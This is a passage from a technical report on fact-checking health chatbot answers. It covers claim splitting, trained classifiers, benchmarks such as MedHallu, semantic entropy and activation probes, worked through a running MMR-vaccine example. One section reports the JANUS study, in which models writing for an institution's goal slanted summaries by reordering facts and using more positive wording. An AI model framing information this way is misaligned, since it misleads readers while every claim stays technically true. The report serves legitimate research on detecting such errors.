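MedScore's splitter is designed to keep such conditions inside each claim. The team tested it on free-form medical answers, including some from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors reply to patients, and reports that it extracted up to three times as many valid claims as earlier methods. That figure does not measure how many falsehoods were caught. The final factuality score also varied considerably with the splitting method, the document collection and the language model, so two MedScore results are comparable only if all three match. Farrow and colleagues considered MedScore but decided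 against it because of the computation required and the number of claims they would have to verify.

Splitting tends to look excellent when people check it by hand. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had split from biographies and answers on science and geography. Only one misstated its source, and 13 needed surrounding text to make sense. Neither figure measures how often a splitter loses a medical condition, the error that matters most for C3.

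### The MMR answer, split badly and well

| | Bad split | Good split |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Studies found no link. | Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. |
| C2 | One dose gives protection. | One dose of the MMR vaccine gives full, lifelong protection. |
| C3 | Children can have ibuprofen after MMR. | A one-year-old with a fever after MMR can have ibuprofen, if she isn't dehydrated and the dose suits her weight. |
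| C4 | A trial confirmed all this. | A trial of 40,000 children confirmed that MMR has no link with autism. (Likewise for the claims about protection and ibuprofen.) |

The bad split drops the two words that made C2 false, so the checker misses the error. It also drops the conditions from C3, which turns a careful statement into a false one. A verifier that compares this version of C3 with the label's warning about dehydrated children will mark it as contradicted, and the checker will then "correct" a statement the chatbot got right.

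The splitter can also make the opposite mistake of adding conditions that the chatbot left out. The shorter answer used so far gives no conditions for ibuprofen. The splitter must not add any, even sensible ones, because that would hide the gap that the verifier is supposed to find.

### Choosing the claims worth checking

Checking each claim takes a search and a comparison, so some developers first filter out claims that aren't worth checking. In *MEDFACT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such a filter to build a Chinese dataset of claims from chatbot answers. They sampled 1,500 medical questions on 23 topics and had the model Yi-Large-Turbo answer them. Content moderation in the models blocked 179 questions, which left 1,321. DeepSeek-V2.5 split the answers into statements, picked out the claims, and judged whether each was worth checking based on its popularity, public interest,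 impact and timeliness. The team then corrected its choices by hand. In an answer about gastritis, the claim that certain drugs reduce stomach acid was kept, and the claim that a hot-water bottle eases stomach pain was removed.

These criteria seem better suited to news than to medicine. A wrong dose for a rare disease is neither popular nor timely, but it can do more harm than a famous myth. A health checker should probably select claims by impact alone when they concern a medicine, a dose or a reason to seek help, which would mean always checking C3.

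The filter left 7,409 claims, between five and six per answer. For each claim, the team had GLM-4-Long summarize the top three Google results and propose a label, then asked two undergraduates with medical backgrounds to review the label.

| Label | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 66.4% |
| Partially supported | 20.7% |
| Uncertain (related evidence that doesn't settle it) | 10.1% |
| Not applicable (irrelevant evidence) | 1.8% |
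| Refuted | 1.0% |

Chen and colleagues then gave models the claims with their evidence and asked for the label. Among models that were only prompted, GLM-4-32B had the best macro-F1, 0.47, just ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model trained on the dataset, reached 0.45. Humans scored 0.77 on a sample of 2,000 claims. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the gap may since have narrowed. The test set contains only about 15 refuted claims, too few for a good estimate of how well any model spots false ones.

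Some claims are labeled partially supported because they weren't split finely enough. In one, the chatbot recommends meditation, yoga and deep breathing for stress, but the evidence covers only meditation. Splitting it into three would give one supported claim and two that the evidence doesn't address, which is more useful than a single "partially supported" label.

### How finely to split

Splitting an answer finely lets each verdict point to a specific error, but small pieces lose their context. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, compared three formats. RefChecker produces bare triples of subject, relation and object. VeriScore produces sentences that keep their modifiers. TriQua, their own method, produces a triple and adds the conditions as separate qualifiers. For C3, the triple would be "one-year-old, can have, ibuprofen", with qualifiers for the fever, the dose and dehydration.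 If only the dose were wrong, the verifier could mark that qualifier and leave the rest.

The team ran all three on 200 long GPT-4 answers, with Qwen3.5-397B both splitting the text and judging the result.

| Method | Claims per answer | Faithful to the answer | Clear on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 26 | 92.9% | 91.3% |
| VeriScore | 53 | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| TriQua | 50 | 98.5% | 95.4% |

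A second judge, GLM-5, ranked the methods in the same order. Bare triples did worst on both measures, which counts against using them for medical text, where claims often depend on conditions. VeriScore's claims were the clearest, but Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes made them clearer by adding context that was not in the answer.

Short claims were best left unsplit. On a set of short claims that came with their evidence, Qwen3.5-397B scored an F1 of 86.2% when it judged each claim whole and 85.9% when it split them with TriQua. With a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the gap grew to four points. Splitting can hurt because wrongly rejecting one piece is enough to reject a true claim. Because the evidence was supplied, the test did not measure whether splitting helps to find it, though smaller claims may make better search queries.

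Splitting an answer into more claims also raises the chance of a false alarm. ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore study averaged about eight sentences but 35 atomic facts. Suppose a biography is entirely true and the checker wrongly flags 2% of true claims, each independently. If it checks each of the eight sentences as one claim, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁸, or 15%. If it checks 35 atomic facts, the chance is 51%. Farrow and colleagues found a similar rate in practice. Their checker flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the answers in which they had planted no error, though some of those flags may have been correct because nobody independently verified the answers.

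The survey *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) describes the evidence on splitting as mixed and finds no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees splitting preserves truth. For health answers, a reasonable rule is to split only where the parts would be checked against different documents. For example, statements about autism and lifelong protection would become separate claims, while a statement about ibuprofen would keep its dose. Longer lists of claims also take longer to check, which matters in a live conversation.

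### Misleading answers in which every claim is true

Suppose the chatbot had written that the first signs of autism often appear in the second year of life, that many children have their first MMR dose at about that age, and that some parents noticed a change soon afterwards. All three claims are true, and the checker would mark each as supported. Many parents would still wrongly conclude that the vaccine causes autism, because they would read the claims together, while the checker tests each one separately.

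Splitting a sentence can hide a false claim about cause. "Autism diagnoses rose because more children had the MMR vaccine" is false, but a splitter that cuts at "because" produces two statements that are each true of some decades. To prevent this, the splitter can work out how the parts relate before dividing them, and keep the causal link as a separate claim.

Emphasis and order are harder to catch. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4, three facts in favour of a decision and three against. The models wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. Across 160 invented scenarios, 20 of them in healthcare, the models rarely dropped the unfavourable facts. Instead, they moved the favourable ones forward and used more positive wording, such as changing a maximum cost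 of $8,900 to "just $8,900". On a framing scale from −1 to 1, the goal shifted the summaries by amounts ranging from 0.15 for GPT-5.4 Mini to 0.30 for DeepSeek v4 in its thinking mode. A clinic or drug company that runs its own chatbot has such goals, and a claim checker would pass both the neutral summary and the slanted one.

Stricter logic doesn't solve the problem of statements that are true but misleading. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* treats this as a limit of the methods it surveys, because soundness concerns what a sentence means, and a sentence can mislead through what a reader infers from it. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) points out that logic-based systems treat any claim that follows validly from trusted premises as supported, although professional fact-checking also covers statements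 that are technically true but misleading.

Adding what is missing works better, at least for news. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of misleading news previews, found that briefly adding the missing background or condition often prevented the wrong inference. In the autism example, the addition would be that vaccinated and unvaccinated children have autism at about the same rate. To know this is needed, the checker would have to write down what a parent is likely to conclude from the whole answer and check that as an extra claim. But the chatbot never made that claim, and MedScore would count it as hallucinated anywhere else in the list.

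## Flagging false claims with trained text classifiers

Once the checker has split the chatbot's answer into claims, a text classifier flags the doubtful ones. The classifier needs the least computation of any part of the checker. Its published scores are easy to misread, because a classifier can do very well on a test without having learned anything about medicine.

### How a classifier scores a claim

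The builder starts with claims that people have already labelled, ideally several thousand. Each claim goes through an encoder, a neural network that processes all the claim's tokens together and produces a vector, a list of numbers that represents the whole claim. An encoder doesn't generate text as a chatbot does. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google released in 2018 and whose basic version produces vectors of 768 numbers. BioBERT is a version of BERT that its developers trained further on biomedical papers.

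A final layer multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds them up, which gives one score for each label. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program takes the exponential of each and divides it by their sum. Suppose C2, the claim that one dose gives full, lifelong protection, gets 1.4 for "false" and −0.8 for "true". Then

P(false) = e^1.4 ÷ (e^1.4 + e^−0.8) = 4.06 ÷ (4.06 + 0.45) = 0.90.

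During training, a loss function measures how far these probabilities are from the human label. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The annotators labelled C2 false, so its loss is −ln 0.90, or 0.11. If they had labelled it true, the loss would be −ln 0.10, or 2.30. The training program works out how much each weight contributed to the loss, changes all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over the whole training set a few times.

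The builder then sets the threshold for flagging a claim. If missing a false claim is as bad as raising k false alarms, the checker should flag any claim whose probability of being false is above 1 ÷ (1 + k), which is 0.1 when k = 9. This rule relies on scores matching actual frequencies, so that nine in ten claims scored 0.90 are false, for example. Whether they match depends heavily on the training data.

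### Where the labelled claims come from

Most of the English health claims discussed here come from four public datasets. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) combine them with a set of biomedical research questions in CARE-XAI, a collection of 17,803 examples.

| Set | Origin of the claims | Who labelled them | Examples in CARE-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Sentences in research papers that cite other papers | Annotators with scientific training | 957 |
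| HealthVer | Web search results for questions about COVID-19 | Annotators comparing each claim with research papers | 5,292 |
| PUBHEALTH | Fact-checking and news websites | Journalists and fact-checkers | 9,804 |
| HealthFC | A health fact-checking site for the public | Medical professionals | 750 |

The full SciFact set is somewhat larger, with about 1,400 claims and expert-written rationales, according to *Combating Biomedical Misinformation through Multi-modal Claim Detection and Evidence-based Verification* (2025).

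None of the four datasets consists of chatbot prose. SciFact's claims are dense and technical, while many in PUBHEALTH read like headlines. A chatbot might write "You can give her ibuprofen for a fever afterwards, as long as she isn't dehydrated", which addresses a person, refers back to earlier sentences and ends with a condition. Splitting answers into separate claims removes some of these differences, but a classifier trained on headlines still has few examples of calm, qualified advice to learn from.

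The share of false claims differs even more. In CARE-XAI's training portion, the evidence contradicts 28% of the claims. In MEDFACT, the Chinese dataset built from chatbot answers, reviewers marked only 1% as refuted. A classifier trained at the higher rate will overestimate the probability that a claim is false when it is used at the lower rate. If nothing else changed, moving from 28% to 1% would cut the odds that a flagged claim is false by a factor of about 39, so C2's score of 0.90 would correspond to only a 19% probability that the claim is false. The builder can correct for this, but only after estimating how often the chatbot is wrong.

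Some of the labels also depend on the evidence paired with the claim. HealthVer's annotators judged each claim against a particular passage, so one passage can support a claim that another doesn't address. A classifier that receives only the claim is then trained on two different labels for the same sentence.

A classifier can fail completely when its training set is very small. *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification* (2026) trained several encoders on 42 claims about health in Nigeria. BERT reached 71% accuracy, but the newer RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 mostly gave every claim the same label.

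### The Reddit dermatology bots

Before chatbots were common, researchers applied such classifiers to social media. In *Identifying and Responding to Health Misinformation on Reddit Dermatology Forums*, Sager, Kashyap and colleagues (2021) wanted bots that would find misinformation about tanning and essential oils and reply with advice from the American Academy of Dermatology. Two medical students read more than 350 posts and found enough misinformation on the tanning and essential-oil forums for the team to label every post there as misinformation. The team added posts from the dermatology forum that contained keywords such as "tanning bed", and used the other posts from that forum as valid examples. It then deleted the keywords from the misinformation posts so that the classification task would not be trivial.

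A BERT model fine-tuned (trained further) on these labelled posts correctly classified 99.56% of the 221 essential-oil test posts and all 66 tanning posts, but a much simpler model that only counts words and short phrases scored 97.29% and 95.65%. The simpler model was more likely to label a post "misinformation" if it contained "diffuser", "blends", "bronzer" or the tanning brand St. Tropez, and less likely if it contained "rash" or "acne". None of those words makes a sentence false, and the model had instead learned which forum a post came from.

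Sager and colleagues acknowledge that their bots might reply to a post advising people to avoid tanning. They accepted this because they considered a missed falsehood worse than a false alarm. They never posted the replies on a live forum.

### What the wording of a claim can reveal

A claim-only classifier uses only the words of the claim and what it learned in training. It can learn well-known myths because they recur in the training data. It can also learn that words such as "cure", "always" or "completely" occur more often in false claims than in true ones.

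In the MMR answer, these cues produce both good and bad flags. C2 contains "full" and "lifelong", which are good reasons to flag it. The classifier will wrongly flag C1 unless it has learned that "no link" negates the connection between MMR and autism. The rewritten C4 also mentions MMR and autism, so the classifier may well flag it for the same bad reason. Its score would probably barely change if the chatbot had cited the real Danish cohort instead, because nothing in the wording distinguishes a real study from an invented one. C3 contains no suspicious words, whether or not the dose is safe.

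For the same reason, the classifier can't account for facts newer than its training data. If a health authority changes its schedule tomorrow, a claim about the schedule will get the same score as today until someone retrains the classifier. The wording of a claim still carries some information. A BioBERT model given only the claim reached a macro-F1 of 0.560 on CARE-XAI's three labels, but that is far too low for a final verdict.

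### Shortcuts in the test data

Shortcut learning occurs when a model predicts the right labels from a feature that merely accompanies them in the data, as "bronzer" did on Reddit. Datasets of errors generated by language models also contain shortcuts. *ToolHACE* (2026) is a dataset of chatbot answers that rely on outside tools. Before it was cleaned, 99% of the examples of one error type ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like". Two other types were recognisable from length alone, because answers with invented additions tended to be long and answers with omissions tended to be short.

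The builders also added the telltale phrase to correct examples. To keep length from revealing the label, they created pairs of examples with identical answers but different contexts and opposite labels. A classifier that receives only the answer can do no better than guessing on these pairs, so they are a good test of whether a detector uses the evidence.

Length is a problem beyond that dataset. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that false answers tend to be longer and to vary more in length, and that length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. A builder can run a similar test by training a word-counting model on the same data, which takes little compute. If that model scores close to BERT, as it did on Reddit, BERT's high score is little evidence that it understands the claims. Another useful test is to insert or remove "not" in a claim and see whether the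 classifier's score for that claim changes.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) measured how well text similarity alone predicts the labels in six datasets. Their control, which compares the wording of the false answer with that of the correct one, reached an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular general test, and 0.71 on the medical test MedHallu. These results show that a high score on these datasets may owe a lot to surface wording. However, the control needs the correct answer, so it doesn't prove that a classifier given only the claim could exploit the same differences.

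### Transfer to new topics and new chatbots

If a classifier has learned a shortcut, its accuracy should fall on data where the shortcut is absent. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested this with probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text. A probe trained on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, had an AUC of 0.80 on HaluBench but only 0.48 to 0.60 on the other five collections. Text classifiers may behave differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that a detector will work on a new topic.

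*MedHal* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Models fine-tuned on its large set of generated medical examples beat larger and newer models on other detection tasks that people had labelled. Training on artificial errors can therefore help models detect errors in other tasks, at least when the training examples cover several medical tasks.

False claims seem harder to detect in real conversations. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) prompted six models, without special training, to detect false answers from real user chats. Qwen3-32B did best, with an F1 of 0.64. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) combines several sets of human-marked errors, but reports that some of these sets differ significantly from the errors modern models make. None of these studies trains a health classifier on answers from one version of a chatbot and tests it on answers from the next, although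 a classifier in live use must handle that change every time the developer updates the model.

### MedHallu

The most widely used medical test of this kind is *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025). It pairs 10,000 questions and correct answers from PubMedQA, a dataset based on research abstracts, with false answers written by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model received the correct answer and the abstract, and had to keep each false answer within 10% of the correct answer's length so that classifiers couldn't use length to tell them apart.

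Three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B) then had to pick the more accurate of the two answers. The team rated a false answer hard if all three models picked it, medium if two did and easy if one did. Another program checked that the false answer didn't restate the correct one. If repeated attempts produced no false answer that any of the models picked, the team kept the one most similar to the correct answer and rated it easy.

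When the benchmark was released in February 2025, GPT-4o had the best F1, 0.737 overall and 0.625 on the hard items. The other general models averaged 0.533, and four models fine-tuned for medicine averaged 0.522. If half the answers in a test are false, flagging every answer as false gives an F1 of 0.667, and only GPT-4o beat that figure without help. Some of the other models were usually right when they flagged an answer but missed too many false ones. GPT-4o mini's score of 0.607 partly reflects the test's design, because the team had selected false answers that fooled it and two other models.

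Giving the models the relevant source text helped far more than medical fine-tuning. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.877, and the other general models' average rose to 0.784. These scores are a best case, because a real checker has to find the right passage itself. Letting GPT-4o reply "not sure" raised its F1 to 0.795, but it then gave a definite answer on only 34% of the items.

A small Qwen model detected fabricated evidence more often than any other error type (76.6%) and incomplete answers least often (54%). The first figure offers limited reassurance about C4, because fabrications make up only 0.5% of MedHallu, or about 50 items. The paper's own example, a claimed 99.7% success rate for surgery with "gold-infused synthetic grafts", is also much easier to detect than C4.

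*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) has since tested newer models on MedHallu, one of 30 medical benchmarks it ran on 61 models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the benchmarks with automatically checkable answers, ahead of GPT-5.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. That ranking averages MedHallu with many exam-style tests, so it doesn't show how well any of these models detects false answers.

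### Whether a detector highlights the wrong words

A flag is more useful if it shows the reader what is wrong. For C2, the checker should highlight "full, lifelong" but not "one dose of the MMR vaccine". Some developers promise this kind of explanation because their detectors split an answer into small pieces and score each one.

In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors could locate the error in a statement. They took correct statements from MedHallu, had a language model insert a single error into each, and recorded its position. The 300 errors (295 of them usable) included swapped names, altered relations, wrong mechanisms and invented facts. A detector scored a hit if the piece of text it rated most suspicious shared at least one substantial word with the error.

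A random pick is more likely to land on an error when an answer is split into large pieces than into small ones, so the team subtracted the random pick's success rate from the detector's. If an answer has four clauses and one is wrong, a random pick succeeds 25% of the time, so a detector that succeeds 40% of the time scores 15 percentage points.

| Detector | Piece it highlights | Hits | Random pick | Gain in points |
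|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause-by-clause comparison with the evidence | Clause | 62.0% | 41.7% | 20.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Sentence | 81.4% | 68.7% | 12.6 |
| FAVA | Phrase | 55.3% | about 18.8% | 36.5 |
| AdaTriple | Subject, relation and object | 39.3% | 36.0% | 3.3 (could be chance) |

The poor result is more credible because AdaTriple is the team's own earlier system. It turns an answer into triples, and for about 41% of the items, none of these overlapped with the error. When the inserted error was the word "Norway", for example, it extracted no triples. Yet it had the second-highest average F1 of the five detectors compared, scoring 0.609 for detecting false answers across five datasets. A developer who looked only at that score would miss that AdaTriple's explanations were little better than random.

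FAVA, a model trained specifically to mark wrong phrases, had the largest gain, though any phrase it marked could count as a hit, not just a top-ranked one. It found only 33% of invented facts, the error type closest to C4, compared with 67% of altered relations.

The team also examined 40 of MedHallu's original false answers, without inserted errors. Three language models largely agreed on which words were wrong, but a human expert reviewed 18 of their choices and fully accepted only one. Most of these answers reversed a study's conclusion, so the error wasn't confined to a single phrase. A reversed finding can sound as plausible as the original, which may also explain why models do so badly on MedHallu without the source text.

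### Small classifiers and large judges

Instead of training a classifier, a builder can prompt a large language model to judge each claim. The large model needs no labelled claims and contains far more medical knowledge, but a small model with good training data can sometimes match it. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on generated examples. On a general test, it had a macro-F1 of 0.797, against 0.754 for GPT-4.1 and 0.817 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on. Reasoning added about ten points to the small model's score, and fine-tuning added three to five. *VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) reports that its small fine-tuned verifier beat GPT-4 on HealthVer, a test of health claims with evidence supplied. Both OpenAI models are now old, so neither comparison shows how a small classifier would do against a current OpenAI model.

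A single accuracy figure can hide the trade-off between missing false claims and flagging sound ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested models on 1,161 real scientific peer reviews, 20 of which experts had found to contain invented content. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B caught all 20 but also flagged 252 sound reviews. Claude Opus 4.7, which was prompted but not fine-tuned, caught 17 and wrongly flagged about three. The fine-tuned model is the better first filter if something else will check its flags. If the flags go straight to a parent, Claude's three misses may be worth accepting to avoid about 250 false warnings.

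A judge model can need orders of magnitude more computation than a small classifier such as BERT. Computation grows roughly with a model's number of parameters times the number of tokens it processes. BERT's basic version has 110 million parameters and might process 30 tokens for one claim. A judge with 4 billion parameters that reads 300 tokens of instructions and writes 500 tokens of reasoning does about 1,000 times as much computation. Warner and colleagues estimated that running an open model on one medical question costs $0.0004 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and $0.0077 for the much larger GLM 4.7. At those prices, judging four claims in each of a million answers would cost about $1,600 with Qwen3 and $31,000 with GLM 4.7.

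The encoder is also faster, because it processes a claim in one pass and can handle many claims together, while a judge writes its reasoning one token at a time. But the encoder gives only a score, such as 0.90, while the judge can also give a reason that a parent or reviewer can read and check, though the reason may be wrong.

A builder can also use both, with the judge examining only the claims that the classifier flags. The judge can then remove false alarms, but it never receives the false claims that the classifier missed. These will mostly be ordinary-sounding claims like C3, which is the reason for checking every claim about a medicine, whatever its score.

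## Flagging doubtful claims from the chatbot's own uncertainty

A text classifier uses only the wording of C4, but the language model that wrote C4 provides three other signals that a checker can use without consulting an outside source. The model computed a probability for every token it might have written instead, it might give a different number if asked again, and its internal activations may differ between a familiar fact and an invented one. The first two signals measure uncertainty, meaning that the model divides its probability among several different answers. Uncertainty often accompanies false claims, but a model can also be certain and wrong.

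### Token probabilities

Suppose that after "A trial of", the model gives "40,000" a probability of 0.06 and divides the rest among dozens of other numbers. The token's perplexity is 1 ÷ 0.06, or about 17, compared with close to 1 for a token the model was sure of. Entropy, −Σ p ln p over all possible next tokens, is high when many continuations are plausible. A checker can flag a claim if any token in it scores above a threshold on either measure.

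Both measures can be high just because the wording varies, since a model also divides its probability among wordings. "One dose", "a single dose" and "just one jab" mean the same, so each may be fairly unlikely even if the model always gives the same number. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), perplexity and entropy each had an AUC of 0.71 for separating invented details from real ones in long answers by Llama-3.3-70B. On health questions, the AUC was about 0.65. The team also asked two Llama models whether a sentence of their own contained a hallucination. This worked fairly well for short trivia answers (AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89) but poorly for long answers (0.58 to 0.68).

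### Semantic entropy

Self-consistency checks sample several answers to the same question from the model and compare them. SelfCheckGPT, an early example from 2023, relies on the idea that invented content varies between samples while facts stay the same. The simplest comparisons count words. *SelfCheck-Eval*, for instance, includes a module that measures how often an answer's words, or close synonyms, recur in the other samples.

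Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared meanings instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. A "discrete" version just counts the answers.
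4. Compute the entropy over the groups, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is a group's share.

Suppose the checker asks how many MMR doses a child needs and gets these ten answers.

| Meaning | Answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doses ("Two", "2 doses", "A child needs two"...) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| One dose | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Three doses | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90, on a scale from 0, when all ten answers mean the same thing, to 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning. If the model had answered "two" in ten different wordings, the semantic entropy would be 0, but an entropy over exact wordings would be 2.30.

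The grouping step can wrongly separate answers that agree on the number of doses. If two of the six "two doses" answers add that the second is due at 18 months, a strict comparison may put those two in a separate group. The entropy then rises to 1.28, even though the share of answers giving each number has not changed. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar failure in which the method separated answers giving a full date from those giving only the year. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such splits inflate the entropy of short trivia answers in particular.

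Semantic entropy also measures how much the sampled answers to a question vary, not how well they match the answer the parent received. Suppose nine of the ten samples give the number of doses as two, but the chatbot sent the parent the tenth, which gives it as one. The entropy is only 0.33, lower than in the table, even though nine samples contradict the claim. A checker should therefore also count how many samples agree with the claim.

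In the main tests, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.79 for predicting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings, averaged over 30 combinations of model and question set. One of the question sets covered the life sciences. The models were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, all now old. For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies, split them into claims, and generated questions that each claim might answer. They then sampled three new answers per question and computed the entropy over those answers plus the original claim. A health checker would work the same way. For C4, it might ask how many children took part in the trial that confirmed the safety of MMR. The model should receive the question without the original answer, because otherwise it may copy "40,000".

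Semantic entropy has worked reasonably well on medical questions. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared uncertainty measures for ten open models on 1,810 exam questions from 11 specialties, and semantic entropy did best overall. Its reliability varied by specialty and type of question. Models that separated right from wrong answers well didn't always have accurate confidence levels; Llama-3.2-3B separated them best, but its confidence levels were among the least accurate. The exam format also made answers easy to group, because each had to choose one of four options, while claims about something like a child's fever have no fixed set of options.

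A single threshold may also treat patients unequally. *Calibrated?* (2026), which used semantic entropy with ten samples, reports that mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion distorts both models' accuracy and their confidence on medical questions.

The method's main practical drawback is the computation it requires. It takes roughly ten times as much as answering the question once, according to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post by OATML, the Oxford group behind the method. The number of comparisons also grows faster than the number of sampled answers. Ten answers, for example, form 45 pairs.

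### A probe trained on web-search labels

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a vector, thousands of numbers long in a large model. These vectors are its internal activations. A linear probe takes the vector h from one layer and computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where w and b are learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The last layer of a text classifier does much the same calculation, but here the input comes from inside the chatbot. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model has to produce h anyway.

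A probe needs labelled examples, and Obeso and colleagues used web search to get them. They had several open models write long, detailed answers about medicine, law, famous people and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each answer, such as names, dates, quantities and citations, and searched the web for each one. It labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information", and the team counted the last two as hallucinated. A human who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test with 904 planted errors, Claude caught 80.6% but flagged 15.8% of the entities the team had left unchanged.

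The probe scores every token, and an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Often only part of an invented entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the last digits. Training therefore starts by comparing every token's score with its entity's label and gradually shifts to comparing only the highest score. By the end, the probe is trained to give at least one token in an invented entity a high score and every token in a real entity a low one. Tokens inside entities count ten times as much as other tokens, which would otherwise dominate training.

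The team adapted semantic entropy to long answers by cutting each answer just before an entity, sampling ten continuations and grouping them. The AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B were as follows.

| Method | Long factual answers | Health answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Adapted semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
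| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The LoRA probe also trains small additions to the model's own layers. This improves detection but can change what the model writes, unless training penalises such changes.

The team took the health questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that it kept out of training. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the linear probe caught 65% of the invented entities in the answers, and semantic entropy caught 26%. If one entity in ten were invented, most of the entities the probe flagged would be real. Claude also labelled the test answers, so if the probe had learned to repeat Claude's mistakes, the test would count them as correct.

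The probes transferred well to other tasks. Those trained only on long answers nearly matched trivia-trained probes on trivia, but the trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 lower than them on long answers. The linear probe reached 0.86 on wrong solutions to maths problems, although these contain no entities in the usual sense. LoRA probes also worked on text from other models, typically losing only 0.02 to 0.04.

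In one trial, Obeso and colleagues used the probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B partway through an answer and substitute "I don't know" whenever a token scored above 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 and right answers from 21 to 10. The researchers consider that loss too large for practical use.

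Their probe targets invented details, so it suits C4 much better than C2. The error in C2 lies in how it combines ordinary words such as "one dose", "full" and "lifelong". Only a minority of the labels cover longer phrases of this kind.

### Nonlinear probes and new subjects

A linear probe can only add up weighted activations. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced it with a small neural network that can learn more complicated patterns. The AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.95 on long factual answers. On HealthBench it fell from 0.965 to 0.955, though the network detected more hallucinations at a 10% false-alarm rate. The paper lists identical AUC and accuracy values in every row of its results. Two different measures would almost never match in every row, so at least one column is probably wrong.

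Later work found little benefit from the extra complexity. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the two kinds of probe differed by at most 0.01 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found differences of at most 0.002 across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the linear probes averaged 0.95.

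Those high scores come from tests in which researchers fed the model ready-made true and false answers and read its activations. Lee and colleagues also ran a small trial on answers that Qwen2.5-7B had written itself. A probe had scored 0.94 on ready-made answers to the same question set, but the main pattern behind that result scored 0.48 on the model's own answers, no better than guessing. Obeso and colleagues trained on answers that models had written, so their lower figures are a better guide to live use.

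Tests on new subjects in 2026 gave mixed results. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in five small open models. The average AUC was 0.78 within a subject but 0.56 when a classifier trained on one subject, such as law, was tested on another, such as finance. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports a smaller drop of 5 to 16 percentage points between general question sets. In *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probes trained on one dataset averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on others, depending on the model. Training on several datasets at once raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five models tuned to follow instructions.

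None of these three studies used a medical dataset. The HealthBench result is still the most relevant evidence, but mixed training may partly explain it, because Obeso and colleagues' training prompts already included medical topics. The result therefore doesn't show that a probe trained only on law or trivia would work on medicine. *MAGIC* (2026) tested a probe on two medical models that answer questions about images, and its AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.89. The probe's input is the model's pattern of attention to the image and text, so these results don't show how well probes work on written health advice.

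### Confident falsehoods

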